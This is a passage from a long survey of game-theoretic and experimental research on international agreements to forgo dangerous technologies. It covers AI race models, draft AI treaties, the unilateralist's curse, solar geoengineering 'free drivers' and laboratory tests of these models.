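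These results depend on the other assumptions. If W falls to 0.7, the thresholds for equal states drop to 0.8 and 5.9, and states at 1 and 5 can pause if they trust each other. If W stays at 1 but σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds drop to 0.8 and 2.2, and the same two states pause even without trust. The extra speed from racing now raises the chance of winning only to 68%. A government's willingness to race therefore depends heavily on how much it thinks racing will improve its odds, and governments may disagree about that too.

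The range of valuations that matters is plausible. Jones's highest acceptable risks of 35% and 4.9% amount to treating extinction as roughly 2 and 19 times as bad as the technology's benefits are good. A government with the first valuation would be just above the lower threshold, and one with the second would be far above the upper threshold.

Even the state at 1 prefers both states pausing, which gives it 0.50, to both racing, which gives it 0.28. It races because it would get 0.57 by racing while its rival paused. A reward for pausing or a penalty for racing worth slightly more than 0.07 would remove that temptation. The state at 5 gains 0.83 when both pause instead of racing, so it could in principle pay the reward, although a unit of payoff may be worth different amounts of money to the two states. It would be difficult to ensure that the payment bought lasting restraint.

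### Other models of the race

Roussel and colleagues built on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which development teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. Catastrophe becomes more likely as teams become more hostile to one another, more numerous, and better informed about one another's progress. In that model, catastrophe is never worse than complete defeat. Roussel and colleagues allowed it to be worse, which produced the situations they call Trust and Subversion.

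The idea that a dangerous race resembles a stag hunt had appeared earlier. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage should also expect a race to be extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the technology. They conclude that states face a problem of trust, and that cooperation is in their interest. The argument assumes that states are rational and put survival first. It has less force for a government that believes in the military advantage but doubts that anyone will lose control.

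*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a rule for when a mutual pause can hold. If catastrophe is k times as bad as winning is good, an actor prefers a mutual pause to building alone if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above 1/(1 + k). At k = 9 the cut-off is 10%, and at k = 99 it is 1%. With C = 9, the extended moratorium model above gives a lower cut-off of about 4%, because a pausing state still has an even chance of winning safely later. One reader replied that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. Such a leader's k could be much smaller than the public's.

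*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, models two countries developing AI that can replace people at most economic and military tasks. Each chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to limiting risk. If both think the advantage of being first outweighs the risks of haste, they are likely to accelerate. If they think the risks are greater, cooperation becomes more stable, although they may still accelerate. Beliefs about risk are therefore central to the model, but it assumes that both countries share them. It also assumes that one of them will certainly build the technology, so it applies to agreements to slow down but has little bearing on agreements to forgo it altogether. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026),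 also from RAND, adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

Governments can also be wrong about each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race to introduce a powerful military technology that might cause a disaster for every state. They find that when capabilities are revealed, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close have more reason to take risks. A state that overestimates its rival may put too much into performance and too little into safety. Openness about capabilities therefore makes some races safer and others more dangerous, whereas in the extended moratorium model a state at 2 benefits from knowing that its rival is at 10. Under a treaty that relies on transparency, governments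 would ideally learn how worried their rivals are before learning how close the race is, but inspectors can count computers far more easily than they can measure how worried a government is.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Strong hostility can lead a capable laggard to use the technology sooner.

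### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

The preliminary paper *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a bargain in which a laggard gives up research towards a dangerous technology and the leader shares some of its other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

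In the model, research costs money and may produce discoveries, each with immediate benefits, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. After an unknown number of discoveries, one state reaches a breakthrough that benefits it and harms the other from then on. Under the pact, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between the two states stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery, or the laggard does any research, both return to racing for good. The pact also reduces accidents, because only the leader experiments and the laggard receives designs that already work.

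Whether both sides accept the deal depends on the gap in discoveries between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the winner gains 1 per period from the breakthrough and the loser loses 4. A laggard one discovery behind refuses the deal because it has a good chance of winning. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader refuses because it no longer needs to fear being overtaken. Both accept when the gap is two. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

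If the loser's penalty in the same example falls from 4 to 1, the pact fails whatever the gap between leader and laggard. The laggard would now accept, but the leader has so little to lose by racing that it won't share its discoveries. Higher stakes can therefore make the pact easier to reach. The pact also fails at every gap if ordinary discoveries are too profitable relative to the harm from accidents. If they bring little profit, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out of the race, sometimes even without a pact.

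A laggard paid a lump sum in cash could take the money and continue its research. With regular payments, the leader pulls ahead while the laggard stands still, and eventually it can stop paying without provoking a serious challenge. The laggard foresees this and plans to resume research just before that point. The leader foresees that and would stop paying earlier still, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, so the arrangement collapses. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat. Stafford and Trager find that sharing knowledge has the greatest advantage over cash when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is a long way off, though in other cases only cash works.

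Their bargain can survive some secrecy. Even if the leader cannot see the laggard's research, the laggard may prefer free discoveries to the cost and danger of its own research. This is most likely when accidents are frequent or severe, so a laggard that thinks accidents are rare has more reason to cheat. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals, but a run of bad luck may leave it with nothing to share. The deal then collapses because the laggard cannot tell whether the leader is withholding a discovery.

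The pact's main limitation is that only the laggard forgoes anything. The leader continues towards the breakthrough and can still cause a disaster on the way, so the pact would not satisfy states that want nobody to build the technology. It also requires the laggard to accept that its rival will win, so it is much better suited to a government that wants the technology's everyday benefits than to one that mainly fears domination.

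Stafford and Trager offer the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a real example. Several countries capable of building nuclear weapons objected to the original American and Soviet draft, and the final text promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology.

Swango (2014), whom Stafford and Trager cite, denies that the treaty was a bargain of this kind, because the United States had not committed to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons and was willing to share nuclear technology with some that stayed outside it. There is also some evidence that states that received civilian nuclear help became more likely to seek weapons.

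### Inspection, and force against outsiders

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take a harder line with unwilling states in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. They estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

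The draft puts the United States and China in charge of an executive council that acts only by consensus. It bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 required, and requires approval for runs above 10^22. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, must keep them in declared facilities under inspection. The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable, because each year better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability to about a third of what it was. Inspectors would interview researchers, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

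Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of chips that can prove how their owners use them, give a formula for how well verification must work. If keeping an agreement is worth 1, a state has no reason to cheat as long as

U × (1 − d) × p < 1

where U is the value of winning a race, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first state to cheat wins. With U = 1.5 and d = 10%, the agreement holds if p is below 74%. A less worried state might have U = 2 and d = 5%, and for that state p must be below 53%. Since p is about 50% even when inspectors catch a cheat immediately, they would have almost no time to spare. Alternatively, the other side could make concessions. If p were 74%, the agreement would have to be worth 1.4 to the less worried state instead of 1. The formula treats defeat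 as being as bad as catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic and can make cheating look less tempting than it is.

Under the draft treaty, short-notice inspections of suspected sites require the consent of the whole executive council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence services, and the draft forbids members to interfere with them.

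The draft offers members security and the use of AI for permitted purposes. States that do not join would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and could face sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage or bomb the facilities, whether or not that state has joined. Scher and colleagues say that the threat must deter even governments that think superintelligence would be good for them. This addresses the problem of the least worried state by changing what that state can expect from racing, so members would not first have to change its mind.

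The threat might work against a small state, but it is much less credible against one with nuclear weapons, where an air strike could start the kind of war that the treaty is meant to prevent. The council reviews such attacks only after a member has begun them, so a mistaken or dishonest accusation could do great damage. The threat also does nothing to bring in the two countries that would have to lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and warned that delay would make a halt harder to enforce as chips spread and methods improve.

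### Agreeing on when the limits end

A government that expects large benefits from a technology may accept a temporary limit on it even if it would reject a permanent one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how agreements could specify when to relax their limits. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveyed, which include the main nuclear, biological and naval agreements, sets out conditions for determining that it has achieved its purpose. Most cover only early withdrawal by a state.

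Finke compares possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether earlier treaties have used similar ones. A state's beliefs affect which of these matters most to it. A state that sees a grave danger will accept more intrusion and less freedom to leave, as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did when they agreed to inspections. A state that expects great benefits will care more about accuracy, because it loses more if a limit stays in force after the danger has passed.

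Finke recommends limits that last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and the parties would have to agree on those conditions. Finke expects some parties to be more worried than others, and thinks requiring joint agreement would prevent conditions that are too lax or too strict. If the parties cannot agree, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a major AI data centre has taken.

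The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date and requires 12 months' notice to withdraw. A state that withdraws must also give up or disable its large chip clusters, and members may still attack it if it tries to build superintelligence. Those terms suit a very worried state, which wants withdrawal to be as hard as possible. A less worried state would find Finke's terms easier to sign, but they give the very worried state less protection.

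Finke's proposal only postpones the disagreement about danger. After five years, the least worried party can refuse strict conditions and then refuse an extension. Companies that expect the limits to lapse can spend the final months preparing to race. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen group of parties could be enough to move to the next stage, but a major power left out of that group would have less reason to join. The analysis also assumes that the parties hold similar beliefs about the economic benefits and see AI as comparable in danger to nuclear war in the 1960s, so it applies less well the more governments differ on these points.

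## Models in which one willing actor is enough

A state that stays outside an agreement can do far more damage with some technologies than with others. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares two projects, each of which would take five semi-skilled people one year. One would produce a single small nuclear bomb, and the other would produce a germ that could kill billions of people after one release. If bombs were that easy to make, most cities would probably still survive, because devastating a civilisation would take many teams, whereas one team could do it with the germ.

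A partial agreement can be worth much less when a single developer endangers everyone than when the danger grows with the number of developers. Suppose four of five equal states forgo a technology. If the danger grows with the number of states that have it, they remove roughly four-fifths of the danger, whatever the fifth does. If one developer is enough to endanger everyone and the fifth state is certain to go ahead, they remove none of it. The agreement still helps if the fifth state is undecided. When each of the five has an independent 10% chance of going ahead, the agreement cuts the chance that at least one does from 41% to 10%. However, the state that stays outside is likely to be the keenest of the five, so the remaining risk is likely to be higher than this example suggests.

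### The unilateralist's curse

Somebody may develop a harmful technology even if every actor means well and wants the same thing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

In their model, each of N actors can carry out a project alone. The project's true value to the common good is V*, which nobody knows. Each actor forms an estimate, equal to V* plus a random error that is independent of the others' errors, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. F(x) is the chance that an error is x or less. If V* is negative, an actor correctly holds back with probability F(−V*), so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

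P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

If the errors follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and V* is −1, each actor has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead.

| Number of actors | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone acts, V* = −1 | 16% | 29% | 50% | 58% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Chance that someone acts, V* = −2 | 2% | 4% | 9% | 11% | 37% | 68% |

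Each actor here is as likely to underestimate the project's value as to overestimate it, but only the highest estimate matters. Beneficial projects are rarely missed, because only one actor needs to see their value. In their working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove that P rises towards certainty as actors are added, unless errors have an upper limit and the project's harm exceeds that limit. In that case every actor can see that the project is harmful, so none goes ahead, however many actors there are.

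One of their historical examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it, but it took only one. The grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two in 1859, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The example fits the model only loosely, since Austin wanted rabbits to hunt and was not thinking purely of the common good.

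### Three remedies

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that well-meaning actors should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to do this.

The actors can share their evidence and reasoning to try to reach the same view. This is slow, and an actor may not know who the others are. It can also be dangerous if they disagree about whether to publish something, because explaining the secret to everyone concerned spreads it.

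An actor can instead correct for being the most optimistic without talking to anyone. Its decision to go ahead makes a difference only if all the others have decided against the project, so it should estimate the project's value assuming that every other estimate is lower than its own. This gives a lower value than its original estimate, so it should go ahead only if the original estimate exceeds a threshold above zero. If the true values of projects also follow a standard normal distribution, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this calculation, which requires knowing how many other actors there are and how large their errors tend to be.

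The third remedy is for actors to go along with the group's decision even if they still disagree with it. They might follow existing law, hold a majority vote, or let one member decide. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, since the tallest person is, on average, no more optimistic than anyone else.

The formula also shows how well each remedy works for four actors:

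| What the four actors do | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead (V* = −1) | Chance that a beneficial one does (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 50% | 99.9% |
| Each requires an estimate above 1 | 9% | 94% |
| One of them decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Three of the four must vote in favour | 1% | 88% |
| They average their estimates | 2% | 98% |

Averaging everyone's estimates does best overall, but it requires those estimates to be honest. Deference also has problems when the actors are states. If each follows only its own national law, the curse recurs between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of the project is the most likely to permit it. A vote among states capable of the project may also be skewed in its favour, because states that thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out.

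Bostrom and colleagues also consider five nations that could each alter the climate. Four agree to abide by a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding the fifth nation from the vote, because it would influence the others' decisions without giving up any freedom of its own. Excluding it may be fair, but would not stop it from altering the climate.

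### Errors of judgement and differences of value

The fifth nation may not have made a mistake. In the model, the curse arises when actors share a goal and misjudge how to reach it. If their goals differ, sharing information may not help and can make the outcome worse for most of them.

Suppose a project is worth −1 to each of four states and +0.5 to a fifth, which would keep most of the gains. All five make the same random errors as before. If each acts on its own estimate, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 85%. If they first share information until no errors remain, the chance rises to 100%, because the four will hold back but the fifth will certainly go ahead. Without sharing, there was a 31% chance that the fifth state would underestimate its gains and hold back. But if the +0.5 was a mistaken estimate and the project would harm the fifth state too, sharing information would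 stop it from going ahead.

It can be hard to tell whether a disagreement reflects national interests or an honest difference of judgement, because governments often defend their interests by appealing to the common good. When the United States vetoed a 2011 United Nations resolution condemning Israeli settlements, it argued that the resolution would impede peace talks. Bostrom and colleagues think vetoes happen for both reasons.

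### How the number of actors matters

Whether actors differ in judgement or in values, a larger group is more likely to include at least one that goes ahead. If each actor independently holds back with probability 0.95, all members of a group of five hold back 77% of the time, but all members of a group of fifty do so only 8% of the time. For the larger group to be as safe as the smaller one, each member would have to hold back with probability 0.995. The risk also grows with time. If five actors each make a fresh, independent decision every year, with the same 0.95 probability of holding back, the chance that all of them hold back for ten years is only 8%.

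Real actors' decisions are correlated because they read the same research, face similar pressures and watch one another. If they all reached the same decision every time, all fifty would hold back 95% of the time, as often as a single actor would. A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose that four times out of five the evidence of danger is clear and each actor holds back with probability 0.99, while the rest of the time it is unclear and the probability is 0.79. The average is still 0.95, but the chance that all fifty hold back is 48%, compared with 8% if their decisions were independent.

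Correlated errors also weaken some of the remedies. A vote or an average corrects mistakes only if the actors make different ones. If all fifty rely on one flawed safety study, they may vote for the project by a large majority.

Differences in willingness increase the danger even when average willingness stays the same. If five states each have an independent 20% chance of developing the technology, the chance that at least one does is 67%. If four would never develop it and the fifth certainly will, the average is still 20%, but development is certain. However, persuading or paying the fifth state to stop would remove the whole danger, whereas stopping one of the five similar states would only cut the risk from 67% to 59%. An unequal group may therefore be easier to make safe, if the others know which state is willing and can afford its price.

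### The free driver

Solar geoengineering is the main example in economics of a technology that one willing state could impose on everyone. Its best-known form would spread reflective particles high in the atmosphere to block a little sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this naturally and cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) cites estimates of a few billion dollars a year for an early programme and $10–20 billion at full scale, compared with roughly $1 trillion a year for cutting emissions.

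Each country is tempted to free ride on other countries' emissions cuts, but with geoengineering the temptation is to do too much. The economist Martin Weitzman called the country that wants the most cooling the "free driver" because it can set the temperature for all the others at little cost to itself. His paper *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015) uses the word "gob" for a product that is good for some people and bad for others, depending on how much of it there is.

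In Weitzman's model, country i prefers an amount x_i of geoengineering, and y is the amount the world gets. Each citizen of country i loses λ(y − x_i) if there is too much and (1 − λ)(x_i − y) if there is too little. Weitzman assumes that λ is above one half because too much may be more dangerous than too little. If the technology costs nothing and others cannot undo its effects, y will equal the highest x_i. The country that prefers this amount, the free driver, gets what it wants, and every country that prefers less is worse off.

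Weitzman proposes a voting rule under which raising the amount requires a share λ of the votes and lowering it requires only 1 − λ. He proves that this rule produces the amount that minimises the total loss to the world's citizens. In his example, votes are proportional to population and λ is three-quarters, so three-quarters of the votes could raise the amount and one-quarter could lower it.

If five countries of equal population want 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 degree of cooling, the vote settles on 0.1 degrees. Only three of the five would support going up to 0.2, short of the three-quarters needed, and only one would support going down to zero, short of the quarter needed.

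| Outcome | Cooling | Loss to the keenest country | Loss to the other four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | 0 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Weitzman's vote | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Free driver decides | 1 | 0 | 2.48 | 2.48 |

In this example, a ban is almost as good as the vote, and both are far better than letting the free driver decide. The free driver has no reason of its own to accept a ban or a vote. The other four countries would gain about ten times what it would lose, so they could in principle compensate it, though Weitzman leaves such payments out of the model.

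Weitzman admits he has no good answer to why countries would give up their sovereignty to join the scheme. One possibility is for them to agree on the rule before any of them knows whether it will be the free driver. The scheme also has an advantage over emissions treaties, because countries don't first have to argue about who pays for what. The theorem depends on strong assumptions, including that every country has the same λ. A country that considers too little cooling worse than too much would not accept a rule designed for the opposite view.

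### Coalitions that want different climates

According to research summarised in *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022), India, Brazil and Indonesia would gain from less sunlight, probably at the expense of Germany, the United Kingdom, Canada and Russia. The two groups are therefore likely to disagree about solar geoengineering.

Whether the keenest country controls the outcome depends on what the others can do. In the model of Heyen and colleagues (2018), countries can deliberately warm the planet to cancel out another country's cooling, so the free driver can no longer count on getting its way. Countries may escalate against each other, cooperate on a shared level of cooling, or sign a moratorium in which they give up both technologies. The outcome depends crucially on how far apart their preferred temperatures are. Escalation makes the countries worse off,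 cooperation makes them better off, and the moratorium could do either. Finus and Furini (2022) call these scenarios "a mix of science fiction and war games" and find them far-fetched.

Finus and Furini also criticise a 2013 model by Ricke and colleagues, in which only members of a coalition can use geoengineering. Every country then wants to join, since only members can influence the decision. Finus and Furini object that assuming outsiders cannot act alone "defines away the free-driving problem". The assumption is reasonable only if a coalition is strong enough to stop any outsider. In *SRM on the Table*, Pezzoli, Emmerling and Tavoni (2023) require a coalition to have a certain share of global political or economic power before it can act, and find that geoengineering can then give countries a reason to cooperate.

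Other countries may also be able to make the free driver less willing to geoengineer. In a model by McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues, countries cut their own emissions further, so that the free driver has less warming to offset, but only if its cooling would harm them badly enough. Otherwise the prospect of geoengineering may lead countries to cut emissions less.

In *Identifying stable and effective solar geoengineering coalitions*, Andreoni, Chiani and colleagues simulate coalitions of up to four large countries. Each includes at least one of the United States, China, India and Brazil, which they assume are the only countries able to develop the technology alone. Preliminary results from 1,833 scenarios suggest that coalitions centred between the equator and 15 degrees north do best for the world economy. Coalitions with several of the four powers also tend to improve welfare, unless they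 include both the United States and China. An effective coalition may still not last, because any of the four could leave and act alone. The researchers have not yet assessed the trade-off between effectiveness and stability.

Hartzmark and Shue argue that sanctions may not deter a government facing millions of deaths from heat or floods. Its threat to act alone might also lead other countries to organise a joint geoengineering programme first, so a moratorium could collapse without anyone acting alone. They do not think this would necessarily be bad. In their baseline calculation, the world is better off with geoengineering, even allowing for a 0.5% yearly chance that the programme stops and temperatures jump. The result can reverse if a sudden stop is much more likely and does serious damage even at moderate levels of carbon dioxide.

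No country has yet tried to set the world's temperature, although the technology is cheap. In Hartzmark and Shue's baseline, the best policy they consider is to start at once. The world hasn't done so, and they take this as a sign that obstacles outside their model are holding countries back. The free-driver theory may therefore overstate how readily an eager state would act today, though those obstacles could weaken as the planet warms.

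### The spread of human motives

If individuals can easily use a technology, a few people with very unusual motives can matter more than the preferences of every government. According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless societies become far better at policing individuals and at cooperating with one another. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

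The argument relies on the variety of human motives. In any large population, a few people will be ready to cause mass destruction out of hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity, even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom calls them the apocalyptic residual. Neither a treaty nor the threat of punishment will restrain them. If one person in a million belongs to this group, a world of eight billion people contains 8,000 of them.

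Bostrom estimates that halving the number of willing actors would lower the risk from technologies of this kind by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person, a hundred or a hundred thousand. If the number needed is equally likely to fall within each tenfold step across a range of three to six steps, halving the group covers only about a third of one step, or 5–10% of the range. If one person is enough, halving the group makes almost no difference.

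Changing motives is more promising when only a few states have the technology. Bostrom imagines a weapon that lets whoever strikes first survive. It would be much less alarming if the states that had it were as friendly as Finland and Sweden, and a change of attitude in a few powerful governments could bring that about. When the danger comes from millions of people each doing a little harm for private gain, a modest rise in altruism achieves little. Raising the share of income people would give up to avoid doing the harm from 1% to 2% would prevent disaster only where the private gain lay between those two figures.

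In this view, agreements to forgo a technology are most useful while it still requires rare skills or equipment. Bostrom considers a general halt to technological progress unrealistic but supports limits on especially dangerous research, such as research on cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers. Once anyone can use a technology, states would have to watch their own citizens closely, and a single state that refused could put everyone at risk. He describes a system in which everybody wears cameras and microphones, and acknowledges that this could protect despotic regimes from rebellion.

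Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group. Totalitarian governments and ideologies radicalise some of its members, so limiting their influence could shrink it, while mass surveillance might enlarge it. However, Ćirković's main illustration is a character in a novel, and by Bostrom's arithmetic even a much smaller group would still be dangerous. Ćirković also suggests mapping possible technologies in advance to identify the dangerous ones. States would then have time to agree on limits while few of them could build these technologies, though a willing actor might use the map to choose which ones to pursue.

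### The case against worrying

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that institutions already manage the curse in most areas. Most cities could probably afford a geoengineering programme, but it is hard to imagine a city changing the world's climate over everyone else's objections. Countries usually negotiate at length first, which makes them share information and compare estimates. A researcher who finds a promising but possibly harmful drug should normally pass it on to later trials, which exist to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where such safeguards are missing or untested. Many technologies that states might agree to forgo fall into at least one of these groups.

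A more sweeping objection is that acting alone has mostly been good for humanity. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists people who defied those around them, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. Conformity, fear of punishment and the difficulty of doing anything new already hold people back, so adding a rule against acting alone could slow progress.

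Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may not favour their principle. They suggest that successes may be more memorable than failures, or that past societies were so deferential that the curse usefully offset their deference. Their working paper adds that humanity may in effect have made one long bet on science and been lucky. Tubman's case also differs, since slaveholders had not merely misjudged what was good for everyone.

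The record of past dissenters is weakest as a guide to technologies that could kill billions of people, because most of their experiments did limited damage when they went wrong, and others could learn from the result. One reader of the essay suggested that people should think independently but act together. That would preserve the variety of opinion that makes a group's judgement reliable, while preventing one mistaken member from deciding for everyone.

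### When one reluctant party is enough

The same mathematics applies to agreements that need everyone's consent, because one party's mistake can block a good agreement. Bostrom and colleagues count this as another form of the curse. Suppose a treaty to forgo a technology has a true value of +1 to each of twenty states, and their errors are the same as before. Each state has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding that the treaty is bad. The treaty then has only a 3% chance of coming into force if all twenty must ratify it, but a 92% chance if fifteen are enough.

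Lowering the membership requirement works well when danger grows with the number of developers. But when a single developer is enough to create the danger, the five missing states could include the one that goes ahead. Universal membership is therefore most valuable for these technologies, which also gives each state the most power to hold out for a better deal. Bostrom warns that holdouts can delay a treaty for decades, and that by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

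A veto can also protect restraint, because one cautious state can block the rest if members have agreed that nobody may develop the technology without unanimous consent. Weitzman's rule gives a quarter of the voters a weaker version of this power, since they can force a reduction in geoengineering. But such rules restrain only states that accept them and remain members. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a study of how binding agreements form and dissolve, notes that making an agreement requires every party's signature, while most treaties let any party withdraw alone. If no outside authority holds members to their promises, a state that becomes keen to develop the technology can leave without the others' permission.

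## Laboratory experiments with unlike participants

Economists have tested several of these models on people, mostly students, who play for real money. In some experiments, the payoffs determine how much each participant wants a technology. In others, everyone faces the same payoffs, so differences in how much they want it come from the participants themselves.

### Free driving

In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020) tested Weitzman's prediction that a free driver will set the level for everyone. They recruited 144 undergraduates at the University of Bologna and put them in teams of two, because teams tend to be more rational than individuals and because governments also decide collectively. Team members could chat briefly and had to agree on each decision. The instructions referred only to "production"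 and never mentioned the climate.

Each team wanted the group's total production to be 2, 6 or 10 units, and every team knew what the others wanted. In each round a team received 150 tokens and chose how much to produce, from 0 to 15 units. Its earnings were

150 − 4g − 10 × |G − ideal|

where g is the team's own production and G is the group's total. A unit of production costs 4 tokens, and each unit by which the total misses the team's ideal, in either direction, costs 10.

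The teams played ten rounds in pairs, then 15 rounds in groups of six that each had two teams of each kind. While the total is below 10, a team that wants a total of 10 can pay 4 tokens to produce another unit and avoid a loss of 10 tokens. The two teams that want a total of 10 should therefore produce all 10 units between them, and the other four should produce nothing. The group would earn the most at a total of 6.

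The groups of six averaged 9.8 units. The keenest teams supplied 86% of the effort, and joint earnings were 82% of the maximum, slightly below the predicted 87%. In pairs, the keener team supplied 91% of the effort. People who control a stranger's earnings in an experiment often give up some money to be fair, but these teams did so less than usual. Abatayo and colleagues suspect this is because the players were teams, began each round with equal sums and met repeatedly.

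Free driving also appeared in a different design. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) put 120 students in groups of three that faced a loss from climate damage. Participants could first pay to reduce the damage. Some groups then had access to a free technology, and the highest level any member chose applied to all three. On average this level was about 25% above the best level for the group, and in 80.5% of cases it was set by the participant who wanted the most.

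Participants who knew the technology was coming also spent more beforehand on reducing the damage, an average of 41 tokens out of 100, compared with 33 among those who did not have it. This extra spending gave the keenest participant less reason to use the technology. The model by McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues allows for this response, which is one of the few ways reluctant actors can restrain a free driver without its consent.

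### When others can undo it

In half of Abatayo and colleagues' sessions, teams could also produce negative amounts, down to −15, to cancel what others had produced. In theory, the keenest teams in a group of six then produce 15 units each, the least keen cancel 15 each, and the middle teams bring the total to 6. This total is the best for the group, but the teams spend 66 units of effort to reach it, so their joint earnings should fall to 67% of the maximum possible.

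The groups' earnings fell to 34% of what was possible. The average total was 5.97, almost exactly as predicted, but the groups hit the target of 6 in only 4.4% of rounds. The total was zero or less in about 23% of rounds and 15 or more in about 16%. Wasted effort cost the groups 22% of their possible earnings, less than predicted, and overshooting and undershooting the target cost another 44%.

The teams had probably avoided extreme choices to prevent escalation. Since none of them knew how far the others would hold back, the total became very hard to predict. The swings shrank as teams gained experience but never disappeared. They cost much less in pairs, at 8% of possible earnings.

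The payoff rule also shows what each team would have earned if nobody had produced anything, as under a complete ban. The experiment did not include a ban, so the first row below is a calculation.

| Groups of six | Average total | Team that wants 2 | Team that wants 6 | Team that wants 10 | Share of possible joint earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody produces | 0 | 130 | 90 | 50 | 75% |
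| Free driving, predicted | 10 | 70 | 110 | 130 | 87% |
| Free driving, observed | 9.8 | 70 | 109 | 115 | 82% |
| Counteraction, predicted | 6 | 50 | 138 | 50 | 67% |
| Counteraction, observed | 6.0 | 33 | 67 | 23 | 34% |

A ban would have been worse for the group than free driving, because four of the six teams wanted at least 6 units. In the earlier example of five countries voting on cooling, most wanted very little, and a ban was far better than letting the free driver decide. The case for a ban therefore depends on how much the other actors want as well as how much the keenest one wants.

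The comparison reversed when teams could counteract one another. Every kind of team then earned less than it would have under a ban, including the keenest, which earned 23 tokens instead of 50. The teams could not propose a ban or talk to one another. A free driver that expects others to counteract it may therefore have its own reasons to sign one.

### Paying the keenest to hold back

In *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023) used the same game to test side payments. Their 264 student participants included the 72 whose free-driving results Abatayo and colleagues had already reported.

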